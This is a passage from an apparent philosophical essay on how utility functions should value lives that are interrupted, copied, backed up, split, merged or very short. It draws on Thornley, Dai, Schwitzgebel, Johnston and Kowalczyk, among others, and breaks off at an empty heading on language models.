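Mina could avoid the research if a life, once interrupted, could never resume. Thornley compares this view to the common belief that if we put out a fire and light another in the same place, we have two fires, however alike they are. On a "fire account", a life must likewise continue through space and time without a gap. McMahan's theory of personal identity, which requires the same functioning brain, becomes a fire account if we apply it to lives. Tutankhamun's brain stopped working more than three thousand years ago, so his duplicate's life would be a new one and the full deduction would apply. The duplicate is then worth 15 − 4 = 11, and Mina should create Bukayo.

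The trouble is that very short gaps also end lives. Imagine a long and wonderful life, except that the person's brain and body frequently blink out of existence and reappear a moment later. On a fire account, every blink ends one life and starts another, and the critical-level view deducts 4 units for each. Suppose the whole series contains 100 units of welfare, and that 99 blinks divide it into 100 lives worth 1 unit each:

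without blinks: 100 − 4 = 96

with 99 blinks: 100 × (1 − 4) = −300

two awful lives of −100 each: 2 × (−100 − 4) = −208

So the blinking series is worse than two lives of terrible suffering, and with enough blinks it would be worse than any given number of such lives. Thornley calls this the Blinking Sadistic Conclusion. A range of critical levels that starts at zero gives a slightly weaker result, that the blinking series is not better than the awful lives.

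A discount that depended on psychological connectedness would avoid this, because the person's memories and plans survive every blink, but it would send Mina back to her books. A defender of the fire account could try to allow brief gaps. But another chain of cases could then lengthen the gap one second at a time until it lasts three thousand years. Either one particular second ends the life, or the deduction has to grow with the length of the gap.

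### Unattractive or incoherent?

If indifference is transitive, it is inconsistent to prefer Derek to Greta while claiming to be exactly indifferent to every switch. But a utility function with a sharp drop is consistent, and an agent who maximises its expected value satisfies all the axioms. The objection to the drop is that it is hypersensitive, because a slight difference has a radical effect.

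Because "slight" and "radical" might seem too vague to support an objection, Pummer defines hypersensitivity without them. There is some hypersensitivity when one difference affects value at least as much as any number of other differences could together, although it is no larger than any one of them. The LifeTransformer case fits this definition fairly well. Composite's value drops by 4 units at the setting where Emile's life ends, while the other 999 settings, each of which replaces about as many cells, together make no difference to it. If the deduction grows evenly, each setting lowers the value by the same amount and the problem does not arise.

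Pummer finds any degree of hypersensitivity deeply puzzling, but he also thinks that some chains of cases have no comfortable solution and that we can only look for the least implausible one. For someone who cares about continuity, the least implausible solution is probably a gradual discount. The size of the discount is easiest to judge in years of life. If Emile's first stretch, worth 5 units, lasts for 50 good years, then a full replacement is as bad as losing 40 good years, and each of the 1,000 settings accounts for about two weeks of that loss. Anyone who thinks two weeks is too much for a thousandth of Emile's mind can give that thousandth less weight, but must then either give more weight to some other part of his mind or accept that 40 years was too much for the whole.

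## What if the replacement is an exact copy, or one mind becomes two?

An exact copy has all of the original's memories and character, so replacing the original with it could lose only identity or physical continuity. Parfit considers that almost no loss, while McMahan considers it a total loss. But a machine that can copy a mind could also leave the original running. A utility function must then specify how bad it is to end an original whose copy is still running, how much a second simultaneous copy adds, and whether a stored backup changes either answer.

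### Two copies at once

Suppose a mind has 40 good years ahead of it, worth one unit each, and a copy would live through exactly the same 40 years in step with it. The total could grow in several ways:

| What a second copy adds | No copies | One copy | Two copies | Loss from deleting one of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Reduced value | 0 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

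In every row, deleting the only copy is a loss of 40 units. The loss from deleting one of two copies varies by row, but it never depends on whether the deleted copy is the original. Someone who follows McMahan can add that the original loses his whole future, even if the world loses only 10 units.

Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, tests these valuations with a gamble. A hundred computers are running the same simulation of humanity. They began with the same data, follow the same deterministic program and never interact, so the hundred copies of you always think the same thoughts. The organisation that owns the computers is running out of money. It can keep one computer going until the end of the universe and shut down the other 99, or it can take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. If *V*(*n*) is the value of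 *n* copies, the options are worth

the safe option: *V*(1)

the gamble: 0.01 × *V*(100)

If each copy adds full value, the two options are equally good. Dai prefers the safe option and expects most people to agree. That preference requires only that a hundred copies be worth less than a hundred times as much as one, so it counts against the view in the top row of the table but does not help decide between the others.

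A commenter under the post attributes the preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replies that people are risk-averse about money because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last, so someone who is risk-averse about copies must explain why later copies are worth less. For an agent who maximises expected utility, being risk-averse about something is the same as valuing each additional unit of it less.

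Another commenter imagines nine identical Bobs and one equally happy Alice, eight of whom must die. It seems clear that the survivors should be Alice and one Bob, not two Bobs. With 40 units for each distinct mind, Alice and a Bob are worth 80 on every row, while two Bobs are worth 80, 50 or 40, so the two outcomes are equal only on the top row.

In *What if exact copies don't matter but future experiences still do?*, Chan supports the bottom row by arguing that indistinguishable experiences happen, in a sense, to the same "someone", who feels them only once. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a different argument, that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. Some commenters under Dai's post point out that nobody inside the simulation could notice 99 copies vanishing. But a person who dies painlessly in their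 sleep doesn't notice either, so this last argument would also imply that such a death doesn't matter.

If a second copy adds nothing, as in the bottom row, then torturing two copies in step is no worse than torturing one, which is a disturbing consequence. A commenter quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. Dai raises the related worry that if other quantum branches or possible worlds contain copies of us, it seems we should hardly care about dying. Dai knows of no theory that explains why we may ignore those copies.

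The middle row has a milder form of the same problem. How much it matters to save someone would depend on how many duplicates they have in distant galaxies, just as average utilitarianism makes the value of a new life depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. The top row doesn't depend on such remote facts, which is probably the best argument for it.

Copies that have different experiences soon stop being identical. In the middle row, deleting one of them lowers the total value by 10 units just after the copying, and by closer to 40 as they grow apart. The owner of two idle copies could therefore add value by showing them different films. This is less strange if a second copy is discounted because it repeats the first.

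### Backups

A backup has no welfare because it is not running, so storing a thousand of them adds nothing to any row of the table. A backup matters because somebody may restore it. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious, humanlike AI who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made in March. The new Shriya feels as if she had fallen asleep in March. She has to retake her knitting course, but she keeps the old Shriya's possessions.

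Schwitzgebel then varies the age of the backup. If it was made ten years ago, Shriya loses much more. If it dates from when she was five, restoring it seems a lot like death followed by the arrival of somebody else. He asks whether death might therefore be a matter of degree.

On the total view, the age of the backup makes no difference in itself. The months or years missing from the backup still count because Shriya lived them, so the world loses only the week before she was restored. A five-year-old Shriya is as good a replacement as any if she will live as long and as happily. With a gradual discount for lost continuity, the loss grows with the share of her mind that the backup lacks. If losing a whole mind is as bad as losing 40 good years, restoring a backup that lacks 1% of Shriya's mind is as bad as losing about five good months, and restoring one that lacks 90% is as bad as losing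 36 good years.

The case is more complicated if psychological connections must be causal. The restored Shriya's memories come from the Shriya of March. Nothing in her mind exists because of what the Shriya of August was thinking, so the two are more like branches from a common trunk than earlier and later stages of one mind. Schwitzgebel has the new Shriya use this point to deny responsibility for crimes committed in July. If someone had installed the backup in a second body in March, nobody would blame that Shriya for what the other did in July, and the actual case differs only in the delay. If this defence works, the restored Shriya is not a successor to the Shriya who jumped out of the plane, but a separate person who shares her past up to March. Amnesia is different because the surviving memories were in the same brain all along.

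Backups also affect whom to rescue. Suppose firefighters can save either two ordinary humans or two AIs, Shriya and her housemate, who both have seven-month-old backups. Schwitzgebel thinks they should probably save the humans, but worries that if they always did so, being impossible to restore would become a privilege. A utility function can give everyone's losses equal weight and still favor the humans, because they would lose decades and the AIs only months, but this may not console the AIs if they are always rescued last.

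In another of Schwitzgebel's cases, Dr Evil secretly deletes Shriya's backup, but she never needs it. He has surely wronged her, yet the deletion results in no less welfare and no more endings. It reduces only her expected utility. If she had a 1% chance of a fatal accident before her next backup, and an accident would reduce her utility by 40 units without a backup and by half a unit with one, then deleting the backup immediately reduced her expected utility by 0.01 × 39.5, or about 0.4 units.

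### Splitting and the critical level

Unlike copying, fission leaves no obvious original. Thornley imagines surgeons who divide Asiya's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have her psychology, and her stream of consciousness continues in both without a break. Anyone who holds a critical-level view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty each count as a new life and incur a deduction.

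Thornley considers six answers, with a critical level of 4. To see what they imply, suppose Asiya lives a stretch of life worth 1 before she splits into Lefty and Righty, who each live a stretch worth 1 before splitting in turn, and so on. Seven rounds produce 127 splits and 255 stretches of life. Whichever answer is right, we deduct 4 once for Asiya's own life.

| Who incurs a deduction at each split | Total deduction per split | Value after seven rounds |
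|---|---|---|
| Both Lefty and Righty | 8 | 255 − 4 − 1,016 = −765 |
| Lefty only | 4 | 255 − 4 − 508 = −257 |
| Righty only | 4 | −257 |
| One of them, but it is indeterminate which | 4 | −257 |
| Each of them, at half the rate | 4 | −257 |
| Neither | 0 | 255 − 4 = 251 |

Two awful lives like those in the blinking case are worth −208. The splitting lives are worse than that on every answer except the last, although every stretch of them is good. Each split adds 2 units of welfare but deducts at least 4, so with enough rounds the splitting lives become worse than any given number of awful ones. Thornley calls this the Splitting Sadistic Conclusion. A range of critical levels starting at zero implies only that the splitting lives are not better than the awful ones.

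These stretches are worth only 1 each because they are short. Each can be almost exactly like part of a long and wonderful life, and the people who live them are fully continuous with the people who live the stretches before and after. This counts against a defender who replies that a life worth only 1 deserves a deduction.

That leaves the answer that neither Lefty nor Righty incurs a deduction. A gradual discount for lost connectedness gives this answer automatically, since both of them inherit Asiya's whole psychology. But it lets in what critical levels were supposed to keep out. Compare a single life worth 100 with one that splits at once, again and again, into 1,024 branches worth 0.1 each:

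one wonderful life: 100 − 4 = 96

1,024 drab branches: 102.4 − 4 = 98.4

1,024 separate drab lives: 102.4 − 4,096 = −3,993.6

The critical level keeps the separate drab lives from ranking above the wonderful life, but the drab branches still rank above it. Thornley calls this second result the Splitting Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that, other things being equal, we ought to create branches barely worth living.

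One reply, based on a view of Barry Dainton's, is that all the branches belong to one person, whose life is wonderful because it contains so many of them. Thornley answers that a world of such people could look just like the vast, drab population in the original Repugnant Conclusion, except for its history. The reply also implies that you could meet someone who is living your life and learn from them what has recently happened in it.

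### Splitting and person-affecting views

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* makes a parallel argument against theories that give less weight to "extra" people, such as those who do not exist yet or who exist in only one of the outcomes. In its example, Anna can either have an undivided life worth 80, or live a stretch worth 70 and then split into Lefty and Righty, whose branches will be worth 100 each.

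If Lefty and Righty are both extra, a strict view requires Anna not to split, because she gets 80 if she doesn't split and 70 if she does. But splitting seems better for her. If only Lefty survived the operation, Anna would in effect have a life worth 170, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make things worse. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Lefty and Righty have no complaint about existing either. So forbidding the split benefits nobody, even though people usually hold person-affecting views because they think one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone.

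It would be arbitrary to count only Lefty or only Righty as extra, since they may be exactly alike at the start. A compromise is to give each of them half weight, either because each is "half-extra" or because one of them is extra and it is indeterminate which. Thornley tests the compromise with these outcomes (the last column shows a different proposal):

| Outcome | Anna | Lefty | Righty | Score with half weights | Score with weights of 1 and 0.7 |
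|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | – | – | 80 | 80 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 107 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 112 |

B seems better for Anna than not splitting, because with Lefty alone she would have 100, and Righty's life is also good. C seems better for her than B, because it contains more welfare and shares it more equally. So C should be better for her than not splitting, but with half weights it comes out worse.

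Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, argue that having two survivors can be better for you than having one. Suppose Lefty will live for 40 years. If Righty also survives, but only for 20 years, you keep everything that was good for you about Lefty's survival and gain a second good relation, to Righty. This outcome is therefore at least as good for you as Lefty surviving alone, and extending Righty's life to 40 years makes it better. The argument assumes that the value of your relation to Lefty does not depend on whether Righty exists. It does not assume that the values of the two relations add up, so Gustafsson and Kosonen need not accept that enough drab branches would be better for you than one wonderful life.

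The remaining option for person-affecting views is to count neither Lefty nor Righty as extra. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) had already noted that this would let the population of non-extra people grow indefinitely. Thornley argues that such views then face the same problems as the total view. If they add up welfare in the usual way, they can require everyone to split into vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living. They can also require us to create a happy new branch of one person instead of relieving another's suffering. And if humans reproduced by splitting, like amoebas, these views could require the present generation to give up almost everything good in their lives for less than a one-in-a-million chance of securing a long future for their branches.

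Defenders could blame these results on adding up welfare, on expected value or on the duty to do what is best. Thornley replies that anyone who changes those rules can use the same changes to defend the total view. Defenders could also say that mass splitting benefits the people who split. A commenter on Thornley's paper says that it is worse for no one, and compares it to an extremely long life that is barely worth living at each moment. Thornley answers that every drab branch is continuous with someone who could have had a wonderful life, which seems to make the result worse. On the amoeba case, Thornley admits to having no arguments left.

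The commenter's comparison is a good one. Person-affecting views were never meant to stop anyone from trading a short, wonderful life for a long, drab one, so they can be expected to allow a similar trade between branches. Thornley's case about relieving suffering is harder to answer because the benefit and the suffering belong to different people.

The same commenter suggests giving the best-off branch full weight, the next a weight of *r*, the next *r*² and so on. All the branches together then count for no more than 1/(1 − *r*) times the best one, however many there are, which prevents the drab branches from winning. With *r* at 0.7, the rule also gives Thornley's verdict on B and C, as the last column of the table shows. But the rule would fail for any *r* below 1 given a long enough series of similar steps, each adding a branch and then evening out the welfare. It also discounts one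 person's welfare because another is doing better. That made some sense for copies that think the same thoughts, but Lefty and Righty may have had nothing in common for decades.

### The pie

The metaphysician David Lewis held that Lefty and Righty were both there from the beginning and shared a body until the operation, so he didn't have to say that one person becomes two. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan show what follows if we combine this idea with maximising people's total welfare.

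Suppose six people, as we would ordinarily count them, are about to share a six-slice pie, and an operation next week will split one of them into a hundred people. One slice gives a person 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 63. If we count six people, an equal division seems best. If all hundred are already present in the body that will split, giving that body the whole pie takes 5 × 32 = 160 units from the other five and adds 100 × 31 = 3,100. The other five should then give up their slices, even though everyone will have digested the pie before the operation.

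Briggs and Nolan also imagine a hospital patient with a week to live and a machine that can split the patient into two people but causes chronic pain. Suppose the patient's life so far is worth 100, the last week would otherwise be neutral, and the pain would lower the value of each resulting person's life by 40. If we count each resulting person's life separately, the split is an improvement, because two lives worth 60 each add up to more than one worth 100, even though the split's only effect on anyone's experience is to cause pain.

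The natural solution is to count each stretch of experience once, however many people share it. The pie is then divided six ways, and the split reduces the patient's 100 units to 20. This doesn't have to lead back to the total view, because a ranking can also deduct a separate amount for each ending, as the swap agent does. Double counting can happen only in functions that total each person's lifetime first and then add the totals of people who overlap.

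A utility monster can arise even without overlapping people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that mass-produced digital minds might have superhumanly strong claims to resources because they could collectively benefit so much from them. If every exact copy counts in full, someone who makes a million copies of themselves can multiply their claim by a million. Counting each further copy for less would limit this, at least until the copies diverged.

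### When minds merge

The reverse of fission is fusion, in which several minds become one. Suppose 1,000 people are about to die painlessly, and one being will suffer terribly, at a welfare of −100, whatever anyone does. We could let the people die, or merge their minds into that being just as its suffering begins. The philosopher Tim Campbell has written about a similar case, and Chan uses one to criticise utilitarianism. On the total view, the two outcomes are equally bad, because the same being suffers equally in both. Chan thinks merging is much worse, because 1,000 people would then face torment.

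A function that only penalises endings does even worse than the total view here. If it subtracts 5 units for each ending, the penalty for letting the 1,000 people die is 5,000 units. If merging counts as a way of continuing, it carries no penalty, so the function ranks merging above death even though all 1,000 people would then be in torment. The function avoids this only if the value of continuing depends on how good the future is, as it does in McMahan's account of interests.

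Chan's own proposal has this feature. The value of an experience is its present welfare plus the probability-weighted value of what may come next, and the value of the world is the sum over all distinct experiences, with exact copies counted once. If the people's last moments before merging are neutral in themselves and we do not discount the future, each moment is worth −100 when torment follows and 0 when nothing does. Merging therefore lowers the total by 100,000. However, this means a single episode of suffering counts 1,000 times. Within an ordinary life, later welfare also counts again for each earlier moment that leads to it. Thomas found the same difficulty in adding up a person's interests over time. Chan accepts that the view favours lives that improve.

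Merging very different minds may be impossible, but Chan's objection requires only two near-copies and a way to erase the difference between them. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, thinks the problem is more general, because the boundaries between minds are already blurry and large minds may contain smaller ones. He considers several ways to add up welfare across such minds and finds none especially promising.

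Merging can also make a person's expectations inconsistent. Suppose you buy a lottery ticket and arrange that, if it wins, a machine will copy you a vast number of times and soon afterwards merge the copies back into one. Before the draw, you don't expect to end up a winner. But while the copies are running, winners could vastly outnumber losers among the people you might be, so you expect to have won and to remain a winner after the merger. You might therefore sell the ticket cheaply before the draw and buy it back at a high price while the copies are running. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* describes this as a money pump and attributes it to intuitions about what to expect, since nothing was wrong with the utility function itself. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky mentions that one could deny that two copies of a computation have more "weight of experience" than one. The copies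 would then no longer raise your expectation of having won, but if the same rule applies to value, torturing a second copy adds no harm.

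## How should welfare be assigned to minds that exist only briefly?

The copies in the lottery case run for a short time and then merge. If a happy minute in such a mind is worth as much as a happy minute in any other, enough of these minutes will outweigh any long life. *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion*, a post whose author used to value a history by adding up its happy moments, begins by comparing two options. In the first, Alice lives happily for 80 years. In the second, Alice and Bob both live, equally happily, for 79. The second seems better because Bob gains 79 years and Alice loses only one. For the same reason, three people with 78 years each seem better still. The post raises the concern that repeating such choices will lead us to prefer a crowd of people living for one minute each to one person living a full life.

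### How far the series goes

With *n* people, each life lasts 81 − *n* years, so the total is *n*(81 − *n*):

| People | Years each | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 79 | 158 |
| 3 | 78 | 234 |
| 40 | 41 | 1,640 |
| 41 | 40 | 1,640 |
| 79 | 2 | 158 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 |

Adding one person to a group of *n* gives the newcomer 80 − *n* years and shortens everyone else's life by a year, so the total changes by 80 − 2*n*. The first step adds 78 years, while the last subtracts 78 because 79 people each lose a year so that an eightieth can live for one. Someone who wants to maximize total happy years will therefore stop at 40 or 41 people. In any case, this series never reaches one-minute lives.

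Another series does reach them. Start with 100 people who live for 80 years, and at each step make every life 1% shorter and the population 2% larger. Total welfare rises by almost 1% each time, and after about 1,750 steps each life lasts a minute. Eighty years contain about 42 million minutes, so on the total view, a population of one-minute lives is better than Alice's full life once it exceeds about 42 million. This is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion with short lives in place of drab ones.

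The post also gives a version of the series in which everyone already exists. Alice can give up a year of her life to save Bob, a teenager, from a runaway trolley. Alice and Bob can then each give up a year to save Charlie, and so on. People who see no value in creating happy people can refuse the first step of the original series, but that view gives them no reason to let Bob die.

Average utilitarianism also rules out the first step of the original series, because the average falls from 80 years to 79. The post's author rejects that theory with a thought experiment in which the only life beyond Earth is a glorious civilisation in Alpha Centauri that includes a copy of everyone here. Destroying the Earth would raise the average, but the author would still want to live.

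One commenter objects to the series of steps by denying that we can always compare such groups. There may be no fact about whether one very happy person is better than up to twenty fairly happy ones. Another commenter replies that we might then be able to compare 19 people with 20 slightly less happy ones, but not 20 with 21, although the only change is one more person on each side. The author thinks each step is an improvement, and asks where the reasoning goes wrong if the conclusion is false. It goes wrong at the halfway point of the one-year series, but the arithmetic holds throughout the 1% series, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must say that a very short life is worth less than its share of a long one.

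### The FrankenWorm

The post describes a "FrankenWorm", a mind that runs Alice for a minute, then Bob for a minute, then Charlie, and so on, without ever returning to the same person. If we picture each person's path through space and time as a long worm, this mind consists of slices from many worms. The author feels that it matters less than a normal person, especially if it runs only a single computation step of each person, but also sees no reason to treat it differently from a population of people who each live for one minute, all at the same time.

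If the FrankenWorm runs for 80 years and each good year is worth one unit, the theories disagree sharply:

| Rule | Alice's 80 years | 42 million one-minute lives |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the moments | 80 | 80 |
| Deduct one hour for each life | almost 80 | 80 − 4,800 = −4,720 |
| Deduct four years for each life | 76 | about −168 million |

If the critical level is more than a minute, each of these lives makes the outcome worse. If it is four years, the FrankenWorm is worse than 1.6 million people in torment, each with a welfare of −100. Thornley's blinking lives led to a similar result, but in that case a defender could say that the person's memories and plans survived every blink. Alice and Bob share no memories or plans, so a discount for lost connectedness would apply in full.

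The defender could say that the FrankenWorm is one mind. McMahan's theory of identity may support this, if a computer can count as a brain, since the same hardware keeps running while its contents change. The formula then includes only one deduction, and the score is 76. So the value of the same 80 years of processing is either 76 or −168 million, depending on how we count minds.

Lewis thought very short lives waste the investment of childhood. That reply does not work here because the machine can start each person as an adult.

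Time-relative interests depend on which mind is running. Suppose the machine could have run Alice for another 40 years, and her ties to those years have an average strength of 0.8. Switching to Bob then frustrates an interest of 40 × 0.8 = 32 units. For a newborn with ties of 0.1, the figure would be 4. Only the running mind has anything at stake in a switch, so the account always favours keeping it running. Before anyone turns the machine on, nobody has any interests, so the account does not determine whether to run the FrankenWorm or Alice.

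The author is also puzzled by two of their own beliefs: that killing Charlie and replacing him makes the world worse, and that creating a happy person is good even if that person will die soon. But the FrankenWorm only creates happy people who will die soon. A fixed penalty for each ending shows why these beliefs are hard to combine. If an ending subtracts *c* good years, a life of *L* good years adds *L* − *c*, which is positive only if *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose Charlie's replacement would live ten years longer than he would have. The replacement fails to improve the world only if *c* is at least 10, but then creating a happy child who dies at nine makes the world worse. With a penalty of one hour, creating the child is good and the FrankenWorm is still bad, but replacing Charlie is an improvement whenever the newcomer would live more than an hour longer than he would have.

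A penalty that depends on a mind's ties to its future can work better. It would be close to zero for a newborn and rise as the child grew up. As long as it rose more slowly than the child's total happy years, no happy childhood would count as a loss. A copy of an adult that existed for only a minute would still incur nearly the full penalty, since it would begin with all of the adult's plans and have too little time to carry them out.

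### Can a minute go well?

So far, a happy minute has counted as a fixed fraction of a happy year. This makes sense if welfare is pleasure. If welfare is getting what one wants, Alice's minute probably goes badly. She begins it with hopes for the summer and for her old age, none of which is fulfilled, so Singer's ledger would contain many debits. If friendship and achievement are part of welfare, she has little of either, because the friends she remembers have never met her and somebody else did the work she is proud of.

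In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) connect welfare with what a mind can do. They argue that "artificial language agents", which are language models given the capacity to observe, remember and plan, have wellbeing whether or not they are conscious. A single computation step could contain a stored memory and a stored plan, but it would end before the agent could use either. People in dreamless sleep also have memories and plans that they aren't using, and hardly anyone thinks an hour of dreamless sleep is worth as much as an hour of happiness.

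Pleasure may also take time. Suppose no pleasant experience can occur in less than a tenth of a second. If the FrankenWorm runs one step of each person, and each step takes a millionth of a second, then nobody in it enjoys anything and its value is zero on the total view. This was also the best reply to the overwritten-brain argument, which depends on the assumption that value belongs to instants. The reply doesn't apply to one-minute lives, because a minute is long enough to enjoy a piece of chocolate. Remembering the pleasure afterwards also seems unnecessary, since people can enjoy a party they have forgotten by morning.

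The post's author, who is mostly a hedonist, suspects that moments interact, so that repeating one happy experience may not keep adding value. That would be a reason to value a life as a whole instead of moment by moment. But it doesn't count against the FrankenWorm in particular, because no one in it exists long enough to get bored.

### Personites

If short-lived minds have welfare, it matters how many there are. On some theories, every ordinary person contains an enormous number of them.

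Worm theory holds that people extend through time much as roads extend through space, with a different part, called a person-stage, at each moment. A person is the longest series of stages linked by the right psychological relations. But if the whole series exists, so do shorter ones, such as the series that began on your tenth birthday and ended last night. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls these shorter series "personites". Eric Olson, who raised similar problems independently, calls them "subpeople".

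Johnston argues that if people have moral status, then so do their personites. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, sets out the premises:

- Every person has moral status.
- If two things are exactly alike in themselves, they have the same moral status.
- Every personite is exactly like some possible person.

Someone might accept the third premise after considering a person who springs into existence fully formed, lives just as you did between your tenth birthday and last night, and then dies. That person would surely matter. The personite is exactly like them, apart from what happened before it began and after it ended. Johnston thinks such outside facts can make someone famous, or the best ping-pong player ever, but cannot give them moral status.

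If Johnston is right, ordinary prudence looks cruel. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) uses a version of his example in which Mark takes a month-long Hungarian course before spending three months in Budapest. He finds the course very hard, but once he is there he is glad he took it. Many of his personites do the same hard work and cease to exist before the trip. It would be wrong to make other people study for a month so that Mark could enjoy his holiday, and he seems to be doing something similar to his personites. Punishment also looks unjust, because it falls on personites that did not exist when the crime took place.

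Personites are also a problem for any utility function that penalises endings. At each moment of your life, some of your personites end, even though you go on living. If personites have moral status and the function subtracts 5 units whenever a being with moral status ends, it counts even an uneventful afternoon as a huge loss.

### Counting one pleasure many times

Eklund (2019) explains in *The existence of personites* that even someone who only adds up welfare may have a problem. If time is continuous, every person has uncountably many personites, so helping one person benefits as many beings as helping a million. If time has a smallest unit, people who live longer have more personites, and that alone makes it better to help them.

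A rough calculation shows how wrong the sum would be. If we divide an 80-year life into years, each worth one unit, and treat every unbroken run of years as a being with its own welfare, year *k* belongs to *k*(81 − *k*) runs, because a run containing it can start in *k* places and end in 81 − *k*. A happy first year then counts 80 times, a happy fortieth year 1,640 times and a happy seventieth year 770 times. Moving a holiday from the seventieth year to the fortieth would more than double its value in the sum.

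The whole 80-year life scores 88,560 units, while a 40-year life scores 11,480, so doubling a life's length multiplies its value by almost eight. This would make extending a life far better than replacing it, but only because the longer life contains more overlapping runs. The score also depends on how finely we divide time. If we count in months, each worth a twelfth of a unit, the same 80 years score more than 12 million units.

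The obvious solution is to count each pleasure once, however many beings share it, as with the people who shared a body before fission in the pie example. Eklund thinks this may work in the end but is not straightforward, because we would have to know when two pleasures are really one. If pleasures are distinct whenever different creatures have them, then yours and your personite's are distinct. The fact that they occur in the same place does not show that they are one pleasure if two creatures in one place could have different pleasures.

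Someone who holds the total view can add up the welfare in experiences without identifying who has them. Critical-level and prioritarian theories require sorting welfare into lives first, so anyone who holds one needs a reason to sort it into whole lives rather than shorter stretches.

Eklund argues that denying that personites exist is harder than it looks, because there may be several possible concepts of existence. If personites exist in one sense but not in another, anyone who denies that they matter has to explain why the second sense should decide who matters. The claim that your personites consent to your plans because they share your preferences doesn't help much either. Eklund's example is someone who lives hard when young, knowing it will make them ill later. The personites that begin in old age never agreed to this and get only the illness.

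### Persons as stages

Kaiserman accepts that personites exist but denies that they are anything like us. On stage theory, each person is a single, momentary stage. "I will be in France" is true if the present stage stands in the right relation to a later stage that is in France. A personite consists of at least two stages, so it is not exactly like any person, and Johnston's third premise is false.

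A critic might say that a long series of stages matters whatever we call it. Kaiserman replies that, for a stage theorist, the series is no different from the combination of himself and Mick Jagger. The combination exists, and both its parts matter, but nobody needs to consider its interests in addition to theirs.

Kowalczyk objects that stage theory changes only what our words refer to, not the world itself. He adds that, even on stage theory, we sometimes refer to the whole series of stages when we think about time from the outside. A utility function that ranks whole histories does so from that outside view, so stage theory may offer it little protection.

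### Making personites harmless

Kowalczyk's first answer to Johnston uses an example about cats. Tibbles has a tail, and the rest of Tibbles is exactly like Tib, a cat with no tail. Whether something is a cat seems to depend on what it is like in itself. By Johnston's reasoning, the rest of Tibbles is therefore a second cat, and we can find many more by leaving out a paw or a whisker. Nearly everyone rejects this conclusion. Kowalczyk suggests that exact duplicates share such properties unless one of them is part of a larger thing that already has the property. The rest of Tibbles is part of a cat, so it need not be one, and a personite is part of a person, so it need not have moral status.

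Kowalczyk admits that this rule isn't quite right. Whether a cat is lightweight also seems to depend only on the cat, but an exact duplicate of a lightweight cat could be part of a heavy one. The duplicate would not be part of a larger lightweight cat, so the rule would wrongly count it as a separate cat. He mentions possible repairs, but the comparison does not depend on them, because whatever explains why there is only one cat on the mat will probably also explain why there is only one person in Mark's chair.

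Kowalczyk's second answer allows that personites might matter. We normally think a later benefit makes up for an earlier burden only if the same person receives both. He replaces this requirement with psychological continuity or connectedness. Mark's stages in the Hungarian class have these links to his stages in Budapest, so the holiday makes up for the work, including the work of personites that end before the trip.

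Johnston complains that this is unfair to personites, because somebody else's holiday compensates them, while a person must receive the benefit personally. Kowalczyk gives two examples to show that the principle does not always favour persons. In fission, the principle lets a benefit to Righty make up for a burden that Tweedle bore before the split, even if Righty is someone else. In the other case, Tweedledee saves for a holiday in his twenties and has bouts of amnesia and changes of character around his fortieth birthday. He can take one month off at 35 or, thanks to compound interest, two months at 45. Suppose the ties from his twenties have a strength of 0.8 at 35 and 0.3 at 45:

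one month at 35: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

two months at 45: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

If compensation depends on the strength of the ties, the shorter holiday makes up for more of his work. It is also better for the personite that ends at 40, which gets one month instead of none, and worse for Tweedledee, who gets one month instead of two.

Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, argues against a different defence, by Montminy and Russo, who claim that a personite wants whatever the person wants. On their view, the personite that ends before the trip wants Mark to enjoy Budapest, and he does, so the personite gets what it worked for. Noonan doubts that this is enough when someone else has the holiday, since the personite has no chance to consider what it wants for itself. He also gives examples in which the desire is missing. He makes his seven-year-old daughter do homework that may get her a good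 job when she is 21. A personite that ends on her eighth birthday does the homework, but a carefree child of seven may have no wishes about her career. His overweight dog hates her diet and will benefit from it later, but she probably has no desires about her future health.

These examples are weaker objections to Kowalczyk's principle, which does not mention desires. But they do reveal a problem with the version that uses degrees. The ties between a child of seven and the woman she becomes at 21 may be weak, so the good job makes up for only part of the homework, both for the daughter and for her personite. Noonan also asks why the relation that unites a person's stages should matter morally when slightly stricter relations, which would unite shorter-lived beings, do not.

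Kowalczyk raises a similar question, which he calls the Person Problem. Why should it matter whether a burden and its compensation fall within one person's life rather than within an arbitrary collection of stages? He thinks the question would arise even if we were immaterial souls. Anyone who wants a utility function to penalise replacement faces it too, since they also believe that welfare is worth more, or protects more, when it falls within one life.

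In *Surviving Death, Again*, Johnston (2024) thinks that the piecemeal replies to these problems all miss the point. He now holds that each of us is an "embodied will", a lasting subject that values things and acts on those values. The persistence of this subject is a further fact beyond bodily and psychological continuity, and it is why we have moral status. If there are such subjects, replacing one with another is a definite loss, however similar they are. But Parfit denied that there are further facts of this sort, and the problem of personites gives us more reason to want Johnston's view to be true than to believe that it is.

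### Language models

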